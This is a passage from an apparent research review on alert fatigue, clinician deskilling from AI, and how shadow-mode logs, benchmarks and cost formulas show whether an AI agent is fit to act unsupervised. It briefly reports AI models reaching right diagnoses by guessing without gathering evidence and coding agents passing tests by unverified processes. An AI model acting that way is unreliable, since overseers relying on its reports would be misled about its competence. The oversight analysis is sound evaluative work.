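Alert fatigue is a decline in people's response to alerts after they have received too many, or too many irrelevant ones. Much of the data comes from prescribing software, because it records what a doctor does after each warning. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of warnings that two drugs may interact, and estimates that clinicians override 79.8 percent of them. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

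Such high rates are not universal. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports that physicians in Saudi Arabia accepted 71 to 78 percent of medication alerts, depending on the type of visit.

A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that physicians at another Saudi hospital overrode 92.2 percent of 7,098 interaction alerts. In 33 percent of the overrides, the reason they gave was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and in 27 percent it was that they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did, most of the overrides followed the advice at least in part. But a doctor in a hurry may pick whichever reason closes the window. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues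 reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent, and only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients.

A high override rate also does not prove fatigue, because the alerts may be poor. A doctor who rejects 90 percent of alerts in the first week and still rejects 90 percent two years later has not tired of them. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue. They recommend recording how often staff respond appropriately at the start, then looking for a large and lasting fall in that rate.

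Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, used the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York to test two possible explanations for fatigue: that people have too little time to separate useful alerts from useless ones, or that they grow used to an alert and stop noticing it. The records mostly supported the first explanation, overload. For each additional reminder per visit, such as a note that a vaccine was due, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every 5-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Clinicians' response to six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

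These comparisons are between clinicians, who may differ in other ways. Overload also does not explain why clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted more reminders. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks, so people seem to grow used to some alerts. Still, more than a quarter of the reminders in the New York records were repeats, and removing those is an obvious first step.

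Fatigue from AI alerts may also set in within a day. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen, but the doctor decides what to remove. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* analysed 1,700 procedures at a Montreal hospital. With AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 49.9 percent of their first three patients of the day, but in only 39.9 percent of later ones. Without AI, the figure stayed at about 40 percent all day, so ordinary tiredness is an unlikely cause of the drop. Later patients may have differed from earlier ones, but if the pattern is real, AI stopped improving detection after the third patient.

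The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies. In some cases, staff had deliberately disabled the alarms.

### Complacency and what happens when automation fails

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a reliable system less. False alarms contribute to alert fatigue and long runs of correct results contribute to complacency, so a more accurate system can reduce one problem and worsen the other. Suppose a monitor misses 10 of every 100 faults, and engineers who still check for themselves catch 6 of those, so 4 go undetected. A better monitor misses only 5, but the engineers now rarely check and catch just 1, so 4 still go undetected.

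*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments that fit this account. In one, doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was also looking for growths. In the other, doctors reading breast X-rays detected less when they expected help from AI.

The broadest evidence on automation failure is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, who combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage, such as analysing information, or took on a later stage, such as choosing an action. For each experiment they calculated a rank correlation, which is +1 if a measure rises with every increase in automation and −1 if it falls with every increase.

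| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people reported it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance and worsen performance after a failure. The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only gather or analyse information with systems that also help choose the action. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose the action themselves keep a better grasp of the situation and can take over more easily.

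Monitoring-only AI tools fall on both sides of that boundary. By this evidence, a tool that recommends a rollback leaves the engineer less prepared for its failure than a tool that only reports its findings, as Google's AI Alert does.

The meta-analysis has several limits. It used ranks, so it doesn't measure how much worse people did. The −0.90 appears to come from only two of the six experiments, judging by the results listed for each. Most experiments used students. The failures were complete breakdowns, whereas an AI adviser more often keeps running and gives a wrong answer. Laboratory experiments can show people losing track of a situation, but they can hardly show people losing a skill over years.

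More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex systems, whose behaviour they regard as essentially unpredictable. A large cloud service is more like those systems than like a student's simulated control panel. The averages above are a poor forecast for an organisation that runs one, so it has reason to test how well its own staff take over.

### Polish doctors who became used to AI

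The study by Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known evidence that AI can erode skill even when it only informs. Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021, then used it or not depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

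Before they had AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI on, they found one in 25.3 percent. A trial that compared only the days with and without AI would have shown a gain of 2.9 points from AI, even though the same doctors had found more before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier randomised trials overstated the benefit of AI for this reason.

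The before-and-after design cannot rule out other explanations, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge several. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may find less, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not remove the fall in detection, but the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The study also had no comparison centre without AI. Detection with the AI on was lower than before its introduction, though not clearly, which would fit with something other than lost skill having reduced detection on all days.

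Some of the fall may be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest. The five women doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent. If the women had kept their earlier rate, the overall fall would have been about 2 percentage points instead of 6. The number of advanced adenomas detected, which are more likely to become cancer, did not change, but they were too rare for the study to rule out a modest decline.

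van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, object to the interpretation more than to the figures. They argue that doctors with reliable AI may shift their effort from scanning each image to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall, and that this is harmful only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. In their published reply, the Polish researchers describe their study as a source of hypotheses and call for trials to determine whether the effect is real.

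### Studies in Norway, Japan and the United States

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) came closest to repeating the Polish study. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

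| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was clearly better or worse after the AI was removed. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times what they had been (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The equivalent figure in the Polish study, 0.69, is below that range, although the two studies counted different growths.

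The results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped and could have lost any habit of waiting for the AI's marks. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the AI and may never have depended on it.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed doctors at a single Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms. Detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may have improved for other reasons over that time, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

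A large American study addresses the suspicion that trials overstate the benefit of AI, because its comparison doctors worked at hospitals that had not received the devices. Calafiore (2026) reports in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* that detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at 42 randomly selected veterans' facilities that received AI, and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at 97 others. Any harm to the doctors' own skill was therefore smaller than the help they received, at least while the devices were on. The study did not test how well those doctors performed without the devices.

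### Whether advice can teach

Advice can also improve people's skills. In Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study, the support workers who had closely followed their AI assistant's suggestions seem to have kept some of their speed gains during its outages.

People can work faster with an assistant without learning. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that beginners' gains on simple tasks may come from "passive pasting", in which people submit the AI's output unchanged. Only their performance without the AI can show whether they have learned, and that comparison must account for other changes, such as in the patients doctors see. The less experienced Norwegian doctors had a detection rate 4 points higher after the AI's removal than at the start, but their patients were also older, and older people have more growths. Adjusting for such differences eliminated the gain.

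The type of advice may explain why the support workers seem to have learned and the doctors did not. A suggested reply contains wording and steps that a worker can reuse with the next customer, while a box around a growth shows a doctor where it is but not how to spot the next one. Calafiore reports a related concern from an editorial, that trainees could come to depend on AI and that this would hide their lack of skill until they had to work without it.

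### The dispute over preserving manual skill

Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that it is "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual skills that the work has outgrown. As AI takes over routine repairs, they want Google's engineers to design the limits agents operate within and to assemble the expert-verified answers Google uses to test them. They also argue against reviewing code line by line. Google's engineers expect AI to at least quadruple the volume of code, and people who tried to read it all would tire and start approving changes without looking. Engineers should instead review the design and its safety rules before an AI writes the code, and a separate AI should write the tests.

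In response to the Polish study, van de Sande and fellow doctors propose regular periods of ordinary work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. They compare AI to calculators and autopilots, and want to preserve the skills people need when the system is unavailable or misleading, rather than every skill.

The two camps disagree more about who should handle non-routine work than about routine work. Google's own plan still relies on people for unfamiliar incidents. Suppose an engineer used to handle 50 incidents a year and an agent now resolves 45 of them. The engineer gets a tenth of the practice, and only on incidents the agent could not resolve. The new role may also depend on the old skill, because somebody has to recognise a good repair to verify the answers used for testing, and today's engineers learned to do that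 by making repairs themselves.

Practising without the AI can harm patients, however. If a hospital that performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year switched the AI off for 100 of them, the American figures suggest that doctors would miss adenomas in about five more patients. Simulation avoids this harm. An engineering team can replay past outages with the AI's findings hidden, which takes staff time but puts no users at risk, and the results would show whether skill is declining. Neither side has yet published a trial of its remedy. Until one does, the case for practice is strongest where a person must take over within minutes, and weakest where the system can fall back on simple rules, as Google's data-centre cooling does.

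## What can a monitoring period show about a system's fitness to act?

A monitoring period can show how often a system's proposals would have been right on ordinary cases, provided operators decide without seeing them. It gives much weaker evidence about what would happen if the system acted, and a few hundred cases without a mistake can't rule out rare but serious harm.

### What a shadow-mode log should hold

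In shadow mode, a system only logs what it would have done. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, places this stage after simulation and before a "canary" deployment, in which the system acts on a small share of real cases. For agents that use software tools, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends feeding the agent real inputs but blocking anything it tries to write or change. Engineers can later reuse the logged cases to test new versions. Hospitals call this a silent trial. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that data from a silent trial reflect the real mix of patients and scans, which old training data may not.

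For each case, the log should record:

- the proposed action, in enough detail to carry out, such as which release to roll back and to which version;
- the operator's action, and whether the operator had seen the proposal;
- the result, such as the time to mitigate and whether the fault came back;
- the system's confidence, recorded before anyone knew the result.

The log should also include the cases in which the system proposed nothing, because otherwise it will omit the problems the system missed. Each entry should have a timestamp, because a proposal made after the engineer's first steps may be partly based on the engineer's diagnosis. Google's agents also log the evidence they used, the explanations they considered and their reasons for choosing an action.

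A system's confidence matters because an organisation may let it decide only the cases in which its confidence is high. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audits, such as checking a patient's record for kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5 percent. To raise reliability to 76 percent, clinicians would have had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's, which suggests that Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong. Chatrath and colleagues chose the rule for sending cases to review using one set of cases, then tested it unchanged on others. Testing it on the same cases would have overstated how well it works.

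### Why agreement is not accuracy

The simplest way to summarise a shadow log is to count how often the system and the operator agreed. *AI Autonomy Coefficient (α)* (2025) proposes a score of this kind. People decide without seeing the AI's answer, each disagreement counts as a task that requires a human, and α is the share of tasks on which the person and the AI agreed. If α is below a target, the developers rework the system.

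The invented figures below show what this score does not measure. They compare the same operator with two AI systems on 100 incidents, each of which has one right and one wrong remedy.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 80 | 73 |
| Only the AI right | 10 | 3 |
| Only the operator right | 4 | 11 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 13 |
| **Agreement** | **86** | **86** |
| **AI right** | **90** | **76** |
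| **Operator right** | **84** | **84** |

Both systems score 0.86 for agreement with the operator, but System A is more accurate than the operator and System B is less accurate. A system that copied every decision the operator made, including the mistakes, would get a perfect score. If the operator is right 84 percent of the time, a system with 86 percent agreement could be right anywhere from 70 to 98 percent of the time. For System A, the method would reserve for people the 14 incidents where the AI and the operator disagreed, although the AI had the right remedy in 10 of them. It would also let the AI handle the six incidents that both got wrong.

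### What the log leaves out

In real incidents, people can see the results only of actions that were taken. If an engineer rolls back a release and the service recovers, a restart might have worked sooner, or made things worse. Suppose System A's developers know only how each of 100 incidents ended. The system agreed with the operator in 86 of them, and 80 of those ended well. The developers can't tell how the other 14 would have ended if the AI had acted, so its success rate alone could be anywhere from 80 to 94 percent. Leaving out those 14 gives 93 percent, which is too high if people and AI tend to agree on easy cases. For System B, the same calculation gives 85 percent, although it chose the right remedy in only 76 of 100 incidents.

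Operators who see the advice may also follow it, which raises agreement without improving the system. The judge in Dane County, for instance, departed from the bail formula less often after seeing its recommendation. When an agent's changes need an engineer's consent, its approval rate has the same weakness, since it partly measures how persuasive the agent is.

A system in shadow mode also never has to deal with the consequences of its own actions. After each proposal, the operator acts, and the system's next proposal starts from the situation the operator created. Suppose a repair takes ten steps and an agent chooses the right one 95 percent of the time. Its accuracy in the log will be 95 percent, but if mistakes are independent, it would complete all ten steps without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time. It might recover from some mistakes, but shadow mode can't show whether it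 would. Google's AI Operator, for example, could never investigate a failed remedy if it was not allowed to apply one.

Chatrath and colleagues replay saved runs only where human intervention doesn't change what happens next, as when a clinician checks a finished audit. Where it does, they say the system has to run for real or in a simulation.

People's behaviour may change as well. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that a silent trial can measure accuracy on incoming cases, speed and technical failures, but can't directly establish that pathologists would work faster or decide differently. Operators in a shadow trial still handle every case themselves. Once the system acts, they may check less and lose practice, so they may become worse at catching its mistakes.

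### Hiding, reviewing and randomising

Hiding the system's recommendations prevents them from influencing the operator, but it also withholds warnings that might have helped. An organisation can withhold fewer warnings by hiding the recommendations in only a random share of cases.

Experts can then review the cases in which the AI and the operator disagreed. They should not know which proposal came from the AI or how the incident ended, because a known success makes the operator's choice look better than it may have been. Reviewing only the disagreements would show that System A beats the operator by 6 points, but would miss the six incidents that both got wrong. Reviewers therefore need a sample of agreements too, and of cases in which the system stayed silent. (The panel that reviewed AI Consult's red warnings in Kenya saw only cases with a warning, so it could not count the dangers the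 tool had missed.)

*How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) adds a way to check why a diagnosis was wrong. A second program receives the correct cause and tries to build a chain of evidence to it from the data the AI had. If it succeeds, the AI misread available evidence. If it finds no chain, the AI may have needed better data, and a better model might not have helped.

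Observing the results of the system's actions requires letting it act. One way is a randomised trial on minor incidents, as suggested earlier for AI Operator, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises limiting the risk before letting a system act in safety-critical networks. Dry runs help limit that risk. Google requires that every tool its agents use predict the effects of a change, including how much of the service it would affect, before making the change. A dry run can expose a dangerous proposal, but its prediction may be wrong.

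### Estimating an untried policy from past decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one way of choosing actions would have worked, using a log of decisions made in another way. *AI as an intervention* recommends it alongside silent trials for choosing a medical AI before an expensive randomised trial. The basic formula is

V = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ.

The log has n cases. In case i, xᵢ is what was known at the time, aᵢ is the action the operator took, and rᵢ is the result, here 1 if the incident ended within an hour and 0 otherwise. μ is the probability that operators take that action in such a case, and π is the probability that the AI would. If the AI always makes the same choice in the same situation, π is 1 when its choice matches the logged action and 0 otherwise. The formula then uses only the matching cases, and gives more weight to those in which operators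 rarely take the action the AI chose.

Suppose an AI would restart the service in every incident. The log contains 500 mild incidents and 500 severe ones. Operators restarted the service in 80 percent of the mild incidents and 20 percent of the severe ones.

| Incidents | Restarts | Ended within an hour | Weight of each | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mild | 400 | 360 | 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 | 450 |
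| 500 severe | 100 | 50 | 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 | 250 |
| All 1,000 | 500 | 410 | | 700 |

Of the restarts in the log, 82 percent worked. That figure overstates how often the AI would succeed by restarting the service every time, because operators mostly restarted it when the incident was mild. The weighted estimate for restarting every time is 70 percent.

The method works only if operators sometimes take the AI's proposed action in every kind of case where the AI would propose it. If no engineer ever restarts the main database, the log contains no information about what would happen if an agent did. If engineers restart it in 1 percent of cases, each restart gets a weight of 100, and one lucky result can distort the estimate. Repairs with many steps make this worse because the weights of the steps multiply. If the operator had an even chance of matching the AI at each of ten steps, only about one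 repair in 1,000 would match throughout.

The log must also include whatever influenced both the operator's choice and the result. If engineers restart a service only when a colleague has told them it is safe, and nobody records the conversation, the estimate will be too favourable to restarting. Randomising between two acceptable remedies avoids this problem, because the probability of choosing each one is then known.

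### How Google scores its agents' proposals

Google tests its incident agents against records of what engineers did. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how Google grades these records by quality. Software produces "Bronze" labels using simple rules. It also produces "Silver" labels, whose confidence Google calibrates against "Gold" labels verified by human experts. Experts keep reviewing a varied sample of incidents to produce more Gold labels.

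Google grades the data because wrong labels distort the score. Suppose 800 of an agent's 1,000 proposals match the Bronze labels, for an observed precision (positive predictive value) of 80 percent. Experts check a sample and find that the agent was right in 95 percent of the matches and in 40 percent of the mismatches, where the label was wrong. The true precision is then 84 percent. If they had found the agent right in only 85 percent of the matches and 10 percent of the mismatches, it would be 70 percent.

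Every night, Google tests its agents on recent incidents, using a language model to grade the investigation and fixed rules to score the final proposal. The proposal must match the Gold record exactly, including the program and version to restore, so one that only says "roll back" is marked wrong. This standard is sensible for a system that will act, because the system would have to supply those details itself. But it can also mark down a different remedy that would have worked just as well.

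The Gold data come partly from ordinary work. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software lists the remedies the engineer probably applied, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the list. This saves experts a tedious job, but if a tired engineer accepts a wrong entry, it becomes a Gold label. The engineer may also not have applied the best remedy. Google requires sustained success against Gold data before letting an agent act alone, though Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't give the required success rate.

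### How a plausible diagnosis can be wrong

Strict scoring matters because language models can produce diagnoses that sound right but are useless. *CloudIR-Bench* includes an incident in which Google customers could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. The model's diagnosis was a fault in the "backend service, API, or database" that handled uploads. The real cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The wrong answer still scored high on automatic measures of text similarity because it repeated the symptoms in the right words.

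People checked 375 diagnoses from three models in that benchmark and judged 99 (26 percent) correct. Only seven of those 99 were precise. Most of the other 92 lacked details, so they would probably fail a test as strict as Google's. The models are now old, and they saw only a title and a short summary of each incident.

#### Right answers without the evidence

A system can also reach a correct diagnosis partly by guessing. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) created 754 faults in two test applications, recorded what diagnostic tools returned, and replayed the recordings to 11 models. The best model on one application named both the faulty component and the type of fault in 78 percent of cases, and the best on the other did so in 68 percent. GPT-5 gave the right answer without collecting all the evidence for it in 33.1 and 29.4 percent of cases on the two applications.

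The researchers audited 100 such runs from three models to see whether their standard of evidence was too narrow. In five, the model had established the cause in another valid way. In 73, it had stopped at a revealing error message without tracing the source, and in 22 it had guessed from evidence that fitted more than one fault.

In a shadow log, these guesses would count as successes. They would be less reliable when the same error message had a different cause, and some would leave an agent unable to make the repair. In one run, the model correctly reported that a service was using the wrong database port but never looked up the right one.

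Other benchmarks show the same gap. In *OpenRCA 2.0*, Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 500 failures. The models named at least one service that was at fault in 76.0 percent of cases, but connected it to the symptom by a verified chain of causes in only 61.5 percent. They identified the exact set of causes in 20.7 percent. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study of coding agents in which, depending on the model, up to 23.2 percent of the runs that passed their tests reached the fix by a chaotic or unverified process.

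An agent's own checks can mislead it too. Wang and colleagues describe agents that tested a connection on the wrong port and took the resulting failure as a symptom of the outage. Other agents blamed the service that reported a database error, rather than the database itself.

Logging the agent's reasoning can help reviewers find such mistakes. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) reports on 48,000 simulated diagnoses by openly available models, some of them small. Even with three guesses, the best model named both the place and the type of fault in 36 percent of cases on one set of failures and 9 percent on a harder set. Four patterns in the models' reasoning were the clearest signs of a wrong answer: settling on one explanation too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily and ignoring evidence against an earlier claim. When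 one of these was present, a correct diagnosis was at least 45 percent less likely.

A system's average accuracy can hide a whole class of failures. On the larger application in *Cloud-OpsBench*, GPT-5 was right on 88 percent of easy faults, 89 percent of medium ones and none of the hard ones. It would have looked ready to act after a monitoring period with few hard faults.

### How many clean cases are enough?

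Suppose a system goes through n cases without a single harmful proposal. If the true rate of harmful proposals is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence, which is approximately

p = 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the rate could still be about 1 percent. The table shows how long a team with 100 suitable incidents a month would need to wait for stronger evidence.

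| Rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 100 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.5 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 25 years |

A single harmful proposal raises the number of cases needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 to about 47,000. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every harmful proposal. If they notice only half, 300 apparently clean cases are compatible with a rate of 2 percent.

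Related failures weaken the evidence further. One faulty release can set off ten alerts, and a system that handles the first correctly will probably handle the other nine correctly too. If 300 alerts come from 30 such releases and the system always gets a whole group right or wrong, the team has only 30 independent cases, and the rate of harmful proposals could be nearly 10 percent. When the alerts in a group are only partly related, a common approximation is

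effective number of cases = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],

where m is the number of alerts in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 300 alerts are worth about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit is roughly 5.5 percent.

The count also applies only to the system and conditions that produced it. When Wang and colleagues replaced a simple control loop with the coding tool Codex but kept the same model, GLM-5.1, the share of investigations with complete evidence rose from 68 to 83 percent on one application. An old record can therefore be a poor guide after a change of model or control software. Moving traffic away from a group of machines may be safe on a quiet night but cause an outage at peak load. If the monitoring period included no such peak, engineers would learn little about that danger even from 30,000 clean cases. They can stage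 peaks and rare faults in a test system instead of waiting for them, but only those they think of.

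## How should the choice between informing and acting be made?

An organisation should let a system act when the harm from its mistakes and the work of supervising it would, on average, be a smaller burden than leaving the decision to an informed person. The choice depends on the error rate estimated during a monitoring period, the harm each mistake does, and how long people take to respond.

### Comparing the expected costs

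For one type of case, the two costs are

cost of informing = e_H × L_H + D + W,

cost of acting = e_A × L_A + S.

Here e_H is the share of cases the informed human gets wrong, and L_H is the average cost of such an error. D is the cost of waiting for the person, and W is the cost of the person's time. For the AI, e_A is the error rate, L_A is the cost of an error, and S is the cost of supervision.

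Suppose informed engineers choose the wrong remedy in 6 percent of incidents, each error costs $1,000, and delay and labour cost $10 per incident. Informing then costs 6% × $1,000 + $10 = $70 per incident. Suppose also that an AI that acts is wrong in 4 percent of incidents, each of its errors costs $1,500, and supervision costs $5 per incident. Acting then costs 4% × $1,500 + $5 = $65 per incident. But if an AI error costs $2,000, acting costs $85 and informing is cheaper, even though the AI makes fewer mistakes than the engineers. The two cost the same when an AI error costs $1,625.

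The human error rate must come from people who see the AI's output. If unaided engineers are wrong in 8 percent of incidents, using their rate would put the human cost at $90 and make acting look better than it is. The AI's rate is also uncertain. If the 4 percent comes from 500 monitored incidents, the true rate could plausibly be 6 percent, which would raise the cost of acting to $95, so an expected saving of $5 is a weak reason to hand over control.

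### Why an agent's mistakes can cost more

Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that an agent's failures can reach further and spread faster than a person's, because an agent works quickly and in many places. An engineer who wrongly takes one data centre out of service may notice the mistake before repeating it. An agent that responds to alerts from twenty data centres could make the same mistake in several at once and overload the rest.

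Some actions are also hard to reverse. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when AI-written changes arrive quickly, restoring an earlier version of a program may remove dozens of later changes, including security fixes. They recommend having a way to switch off only the faulty feature. An agent restricted to such narrow changes might do less damage when it makes a mistake than an engineer who rolls back everything.

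*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a formula for errors that build on one another. If a is the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, the expected cost per action is

T = c × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa),

where c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β expresses how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread (β = 0), the organisation should review everything when h is greater than c, and nothing when it is smaller. If they do spread and h is smaller than c, the cheapest choice may lie in between, at

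a = (c − h) / (2βh).

In the paper's example, harm is a third of the review cost and the best share of unreviewed actions is 78 percent, which implies a β of about 1.3. If a review costs $3, the cost per action is $3.00 with every action reviewed, $2.28 with none reviewed, and $2.22 with 22 percent reviewed. Partial review saves only six cents per action over no review. The formula is conceptual, and nobody has estimated β from data. It also treats all actions alike, whereas an organisation that reviewed the riskiest ones would save more.

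### Letting the AI decide only some cases

An AI that should not decide every case may still be the better choice for some of them. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule for selective automation. The AI should act when its probability of being right is above

1 − (cost of asking a person / cost of a wrong action).

If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, the AI should act only when it is more than 75 percent confident that the action is right. This rule assumes that the person always answers correctly, but people make mistakes too, and how often they do depends on the case and on what the AI has told them.

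Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, therefore measure how accurate informed people are at each level of AI confidence. For a yes-or-no question, the AI gives a probability x that the answer is yes. The probabilities must be calibrated, so that among cases rated 80 percent, the answer really is yes in 80 percent. An AI that decides alone is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. If V(x) is the accuracy of people who have seen x, the AI should decide whenever

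max(x, 1 − x) > V(x).

An organisation can estimate V(x) from past decisions by people who saw the AI's probabilities, without testing every possible arrangement. The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the system words it or which other cases it sends them.

#### The fact-checking experiment

To test the method, Agarwal and colleagues first asked 1,501 members of the American public to each judge 30 statements as true or false. The statements came from a database built on Wikipedia. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, supplied the probabilities without internet access. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer and learned the right answer after each statement.

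When the AI gave a probability of 50 percent, participants were right 62 percent of the time and the AI 50 percent. When it gave a probability below 33 or above 69 percent, participants did worse than the AI. The method therefore lets the AI decide the statements in those two ranges, a little over half of the total, and leaves the rest to people.

Another 2,000 participants then judged 40 statements each under five arrangements. The table also includes results for the AI alone. Times are averaged over all statements, including those the AI decided.

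| Who decides | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People who see one of only three probabilities | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | None |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without AI | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

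Selective automation was 2.6 points more accurate than showing people the AI's probability for every statement, and it took less than half as much of their time. Once the AI decided the confident cases, showing people its probability for the others added only 0.2 points of accuracy, which could easily be chance. People can learn little from a probability close to 50 percent. Predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 points of the actual accuracy for every arrangement, which supports the method's main assumption, at least for this task.

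Participants underreacted to the AI mainly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they called certainly false, 29 percent were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while giving the AI's information its proper weight would add only 0.1. Participants also made less effort when the AI seemed sure, spending about 40 percent less time on statements it rated certainly true than on those it gave a 50 percent chance of being true, but this made their own information only slightly less accurate.

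People can contribute less when the AI is more accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol, with web access, correctly judged 86.4 percent of a sample of the same statements. Using their earlier estimate of V(x), Agarwal and colleagues predict that the best arrangement would send 13.9 percent of statements to people but raise accuracy only to 86.7 percent. People would prevent two or three errors for every 100 statements they checked. Unless an error costs dozens of times as much as a check, the organisation would do better to let the AI judge every statement.

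### Costly errors and professional judgement

The fact-checking experiment used amateurs and counted all errors equally. Where some errors are more harmful than others, the organisation should compare expected harm rather than accuracy at each level of confidence.

Agarwal and colleagues made this comparison with the professional radiologists in their chest X-ray experiment. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, treated a false alarm as half as costly as a missed diagnosis, and varied the cost of a miss. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in 51 percent of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. The AI should still decide the other 49 percent, because its mistakes on those cases were less costly. High stakes are therefore a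 reason to use whichever decides better, the person or the AI.

Unlike the amateurs, the radiologists judged their own evidence roughly correctly. In both experiments, though, the best policy rarely gained much from showing people the AI's answer. Training might change that. In the model of Amin and colleagues, if an assisted person has learned not to count shared evidence twice, an AI needs to be more capable before it should replace them.

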